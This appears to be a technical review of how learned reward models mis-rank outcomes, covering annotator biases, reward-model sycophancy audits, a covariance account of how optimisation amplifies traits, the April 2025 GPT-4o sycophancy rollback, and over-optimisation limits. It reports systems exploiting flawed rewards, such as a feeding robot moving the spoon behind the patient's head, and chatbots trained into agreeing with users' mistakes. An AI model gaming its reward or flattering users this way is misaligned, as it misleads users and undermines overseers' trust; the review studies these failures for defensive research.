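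In the feeding task, the learned utility tracked the spoon's position along a front-to-back line instead of its distance from the patient's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in most of the recorded runs, so the two measures nearly always agreed. The trained robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the learned utility was even higher. In the reaching task, the learned utility reflected a weak correlation between fast movement and success, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

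More labels did not reliably help. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. The scratching robot improved greatly when Tien and colleagues gave the learner a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place, although the information it already had was enough to determine this. The method came closer to succeeding with a simulated running animal whose true utility depended almost entirely on its forward speed. With the most labels, the learned utility ranked the better policy first, but the animal trained on it still ran poorly.

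### Why test accuracy can miss a mis-ranking

A learned utility's accuracy always depends on the pairs used to measure it. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy as how often the learned and true utilities agree on pairs drawn from a stated test distribution. The robots' test runs came from the same process as the training runs, so hardly any involved a spoon behind the patient's head.

A learned utility can therefore rank almost all pairs correctly and still be wrong about the outcomes it scores highest. Suppose it ranks all ordinary outcomes correctly but gives the highest score to a kind of failure that makes up 0.1% of outcomes. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a failure, so it ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random outcomes will choose a failure 63% of the time.

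Test labels can also share the errors of the training labels. When annotators favoured the longer of two replies, the worse reply won 60% of comparisons. A learner that has picked up this bias will match 60% of new labels from the same annotators, while one that has learned the true order will match only 40%.

Uneven pairs distort the test in the same way as the training. In the example with the fair, good and bad replies, suppose the held-out comparisons have the same proportions as the training comparisons, so that 50 of 60 are between the fair and the bad reply. The ranking from the policy that makes the good reply least likely agrees with 64% of the labels. The ranking from AuxDPO agrees with only 36%, because it places the bad reply above the fair one. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the first policy, whose average true utility is 0.895, over the AuxDPO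 policy, whose average is 1.20.

### What larger models escape

A more flexible model can come closer to giving each outcome its own score, which removes the reversals caused by a simple form. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed size is always enough. The learned utility can still rank an outcome above one that everyone prefers when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units and a suitable limit on its parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

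However, the constructions need more outcomes as the model grows. For polynomials, the proof uses 8 outcomes for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For a network with 100 hidden units, the construction uses about 1.5 million. A large model may therefore fit any list of replies that annotators could realistically compare. But there are far more possible replies than parameters, and a good fit on the compared replies doesn't determine how the model will score the rest.

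The robot experiments suggest that larger networks help little with this. Tien and colleagues found that they steadily improved behaviour only in the feeding task with the most labels. In one comparison, the larger network's utility was closer to the true utility in situations like those in the training data, but further from it in the situations the trained robot reached. All of these networks were tiny by current standards, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's reward models.

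Evidence from language models is more encouraging about size, but it shows that the data still matter. When Gopalan and colleagues let training change a larger share of a model's parameters, accuracy generally rose, though the gains shrank beyond 75%. AuxDPO often remained more accurate than direct preference optimization when both could change the same share.

Pukdee and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal representations to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested all four fits on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The fit trained on UltraFeedback was right on 82% of the test pairs, while the fits trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets that focus on safety, were right on 74% and 75%. The comparisons in the two safety datasets gave less information about the differences that mattered in the test, so utilities that nearly agreed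 on the training pairs could still disagree on the test pairs. The choice of pairs may not explain the whole gap, since the datasets also differ in how their labels were produced.

A more flexible utility also cannot correct a wrong choice model. In the example with careless annotators, all four outcomes had free scores, but B still ranked above A because of which pairs the annotators saw. A larger model would have produced the same wrong order, which more direct comparisons between A and B would have fixed.

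## Are real labelling errors systematic, and does optimisation enlarge them?

Random labelling errors cancel out with enough labels, but a preference for long replies that all annotators share does not, and a more flexible reward model only reproduces it more accurately. How often a learned utility ranks replies wrongly therefore depends largely on which kind of error real annotators make, and also on how developers use the utility. Training a policy to score highly favours the replies with the highest scores, some of which may be high only because of an error.

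### What people's labels reward

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for systematic tendencies in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which was used to train many of the best open reward models. Annotators chose the reply with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. A Bradley-Terry fit that attributed the 65.5% rate entirely to formatting would add 0.64 to the score of every list-formatted reply.

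The formatted replies may have been better, so the team also built pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down, so that both versions had gone through rewriting. The team made 100 such pairs for each of five features (length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy) and had three people judge each pair. Across the five features, having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with winning, so people slightly preferred the toned-down versions.

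Sycophancy here means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. The best-known earlier finding is from Sharma and colleagues (2024). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that they found replies matching a user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In the rewritten pairs, however, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. The two results are compatible because the margin of error with 100 pairs is about ten percentage points, enough to hide a bonus of 0.4 for agreement.

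Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may believe the error that a good reply would correct.

### What AI labels reward

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with human labels on 27,734 pairs of replies. They used an algorithm to find the features that distinguished the replies, then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length and the other features constant.

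The AI judges agreed with people on roughly 70% of pairs, and many of their disagreements followed a pattern. Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing it raised a reply's chance of being chosen by about six percentage points less when GPT-5.1 or Claude judged than when people did. All three AI judges favoured concrete, measurable advice over advice that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. GPT-5.1 chose replies written by OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

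On 10,418 pairs of Reddit replies about academic and legal questions, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so random error cannot explain this, but it isn't clear which side was wrong. GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal academic advice and was more cautious about lawsuits and surveillance equipment, and some of that caution may be sensible.

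Written instructions do not necessarily remove a bias. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explicitly discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labelled replies according to that constitution, but a reward model fitted to the labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. One remedy in the paper is to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours, even when fitting the labels would produce them.

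### How reward models exaggerate the labels

A reward model can be more biased than the people whose labels trained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models, compared with −0.12 for people.

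Overall, the reward models ranked 39.4% of pairs the opposite way from the human majority. The rate was above 50%, worse than chance, for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structure, because people also liked the structured versions.

This probably happens because these features often accompany quality in ordinary replies, so a reward model can predict many labels by relying on them. It then keeps rewarding them when the quality is missing, much as the robot's learned utility kept rewarding the spoon's forward position after it had passed the mouth. When the team added training pairs in which the exaggerated version lost the comparison, conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

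*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. To test for sycophancy, it kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. It then added a user's suggested answer to the question and checked whether the reward model favoured that answer.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
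|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Each agreement with a wrong user is a mis-ranking caused by the user's remark, since the reward model had the order right without it.

When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with doubt. Accuracy also varied with the order of the answer options, by 2% to 28% across positions. A weaker bias concerned writing style. Scores correlated with how closely a reply resembled the output of particular language models, usually at about 0.1 but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some.

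### Evidence that the errors are small or random

The same audits give defenders of the method some support, because they show that developers can shift a known bias. Fein and colleagues found that length bias had changed direction. They paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct answer of either about 170 or about 480 words. The older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones picked it less often. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old bias, and apparently overcorrected.

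Removing the length bias also changed the final answers very little. Fein and colleagues found and deleted the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separated long answers from short ones. When the reward models then picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique did not work for sycophancy, because it removed helpful agreement along with the harmful kind.

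*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives more direct support. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true utility and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of that model's comparisons. In some runs it drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The true utility of the replies the small models selected still grew with the number of comparisons along the same kind of curve.

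The learner can therefore improve even when a third of the labels are wrong. But the errors in this experiment were random by design and fell mostly on near-ties, as the optimistic theorems require. The audits of real labels and reward models found errors that depend on formatting, confidence and agreement, which those theorems do not cover.

### When optimisation increases a trait

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when a policy is trained on a learned utility with such a bias. Let $\hat u$ be the learned utility, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy, and $g$ any trait of a reply, such as whether it agrees with a user's mistake. Training limits the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As in direct preference optimization, the policy with the highest expected $\hat u$ within that limit multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\kappa \hat u}$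 and rescales the results to sum to one. The strength of optimisation, $\kappa$, grows as the limit loosens.

The average of the trait under the new policy $\pi_\kappa$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\kappa\hat u}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa\hat u}]$, where both averages are over replies from the starting policy. Subtracting the original average $\mathbb{E}[g]$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\kappa}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\kappa \hat u}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\kappa \hat u}\big]}.$$

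The denominator is always positive, so optimisation increases a trait exactly when the trait covaries positively with the exponentiated reward $e^{\kappa\hat u}$ among the starting policy's replies.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain mistake in 30% of its replies, and the reward model gives 1 to every agreeing reply and 0 to every correcting one. Optimisation raises the rate of agreement to 54% at $\kappa = 1$ and 90% at $\kappa = 3$. If the chatbot starts by agreeing in only 1% of replies, the rate rises to just 2.7% at $\kappa = 1$, but the stronger optimisation at $\kappa = 3$ still raises it to 17%.

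When optimisation is weak, $e^{\kappa\hat u}$ is close to $1 + \kappa\hat u$, so the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies determine which kind becomes more common. When optimisation is strong, a few extreme scores can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which rare, very highly scored corrections reverse the direction of change. The reversal is harmful when the rare, very high scores go to agreeing replies instead. Suppose half the replies correct the user and all score 1, while the other half agree, with 99% of those scoring 0 and 1% scoring 5. Corrections score much higher on average, and agreement falls from 50% to 40% at $\kappa = 0.5$, but it rises from 50% to 97% at $\kappa = 2$.

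Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ replies, known as best-of-N, follows a similar rule. If $U$ is the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply, the change in the trait is

$$N \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big).$$

As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring replies, so the result depends increasingly on what those few replies are like.

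### Tracing the bias to the labels

To predict the direction of change from labels alone, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Write $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ for the probability that the agreeing reply $y_1$ beats the correcting reply $y_0$. For a Bradley-Terry learner, their bias statistic is the average log-odds,

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

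with each kind of reply drawn as often as the starting policy writes it. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log-odds of each pair equal the difference between the two learned utilities. $B$ then equals the average score of agreeing replies minus that of correcting replies, so a positive $B$ means that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

Agreement can win most comparisons even when $B$ is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps an absurd one, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is −0.09, because the tenth reply's heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins of the other nine.

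$B$ can itself mislead when the labels do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies:

| Reply | Starting probability | Beats c | Beats d | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | 41.4% | 12.6% | −0.274 |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 35.6% | 98.0% | 0.024 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | – | 5.6% | 0.145 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 94.4% | – | −0.281 |

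Reply a also beats b 49.1% of the time. No utilities can reproduce these figures, because d beats c easily and c usually beats b, yet b almost always beats d. The bias statistic is +0.316, which predicts a higher average score for agreement, but the fitted utilities score agreement about 0.066 lower.

The misleading signal comes from b's 98% win rate against d, which has log-odds of 3.9 and dominates the average. The fit gives b only a 58% chance against d, because it cannot match the 98% without making its other predictions worse. Like the Borda count, the fit matches total wins, and the agreeing replies win only 48% of mixed comparisons.

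The team also proves a limit on how far $B$ can mislead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fit's average error on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the real and fitted probabilities for those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The average score of agreeing replies then exceeds that of correcting replies by at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities stay between 20% and 80% and the average error is three percentage points, any $B$ above 0.19 guarantees a higher average score for agreement. In the four-reply example, the errors are too large and the probabilities too extreme for the bound to guarantee anything.

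### Tests on users' mistakes

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user who is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the replies with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

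The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot's answer. Corrections scored higher on average on the rest, so these reward models more often rewarded correcting a user's error than agreeing with it.

The measurement has weaknesses. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their position, and the team did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also had no real mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are small, and the team notes that deployed systems often use much larger ones.

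A second experiment tested whether the average scores predict how optimisation affects sycophancy. The team divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score. A different language model then wrote $N$ replies to each prompt, and the team kept the reply with the highest reward model score. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others.

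Some match was likely because the same reward model divided the prompts and picked the replies. The useful finding is that scores measured on one language model's instructed replies predicted the outcome for another's ordinary replies. That second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every reply that agrees with a user's mistake. They ask which policy is closest to the normally trained one, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all policies that agree with the mistake no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training with the following penalty produces it:

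$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa\hat u} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa\hat u} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}.$$

For the chatbot that began by agreeing 30% of the time, the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward model's bonus and returns agreement to 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing replies or among the corrections. It therefore prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the starting policy already had.

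The team did not test this penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but nobody has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. A developer would also have to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the team suggests a single value for all prompts that contain a mistake.

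Penalising one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its replies became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

They prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true utility of every reply. The difference appears only in the replies the newly trained policy writes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that it worked. An agreement penalty would also need to be checked on the new policy's replies, for example to see whether the chatbot had become overconfident when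 correcting people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case in a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

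The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

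The covariance identity explains how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Once the combined reward favours agreement, further training increases agreement. OpenAI's account supports this explanation but does not confirm it, because OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Those users could have the same bias as the thumbs ratings, just as held-out labels can contain the same errors as the training labels. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about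 behaviour block a release.

### Errors at the top and at the bottom

Accuracy measures count every mis-ranked pair equally, but some mis-rankings affect optimisation more than others. Suppose a policy starts with five equally likely replies, whose true utilities are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model swaps the scores of the best two replies, and another swaps the scores of the worst two. Each ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly.

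| Strength of optimisation | Utility lost by swapping the best two | Utility lost by swapping the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\kappa = 0.1$) | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Strong ($\kappa = 2$) | 0.75 | 0.002 |

The two errors do nearly the same harm under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the error at the top of the ranking does about 400 times as much harm as the one at the bottom, because the policy rarely chooses either of the two worst replies.

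*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing training step by step. In its simplified model, a reply that scores below the starting policy's average generally does not gain probability, so an error in such a score is usually harmless unless the reply is actually the best one. An error on a reply that the policy almost never writes also makes little difference at first. But for the paper's guarantee to cover longer training, the reply's starting probability must be exponentially smaller. In the earlier example, the agreeing replies that scored 5 made up only 0.5% of all replies, and strong optimisation still made them dominant.

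An error in scoring a low-ranked reply can still do harm, because training can get stuck on the way to the best reply. In one simulation, the best reply had a true utility of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The mediocre reply was much more common at the start, so training on the true utility at first made the policy write it almost every time, and progress then stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre reply at −1 avoided the delay. Conversely, wrongly giving a common bad reply a middling score can stall training in the same way.

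Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve the usual accuracy test. Their version ignores a mis-ranked pair when the worse reply still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true utility. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true utility better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It is therefore still a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy.

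### How far to optimise

Over-optimisation is the harm caused by optimising a learned utility too far. Aouad and colleagues describe the classic result, published by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true utility at first rose with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, then levelled off or fell, while its learned utility kept rising. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimization later showed a similar decline. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

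The September 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues adds the number of comparisons, $M$. If $K$ is the divergence from the starting policy, the largest achievable gain in true utility is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The reasoning assumes that the true utilities of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, and the labels give no information about any others. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect choice among the compared replies gains at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations. The limit on $K$ has a similar form because staying close to its starting point limits how strictly a policy can select among replies.

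In their experiments, the small reward models chose among up to 8,192 replies per prompt, a divergence of about 8. The highest true utility each reward model reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, so more data brings slow gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

The formula suggests that developers can optimise harder as they collect more labels, with $K$ growing in line with $\log M$. This assumes that labels depend only on true utility and random error. If annotators share a bias, loosening the limit on $K$ as labels accumulate lets the policy move further towards the replies that the bias favours.
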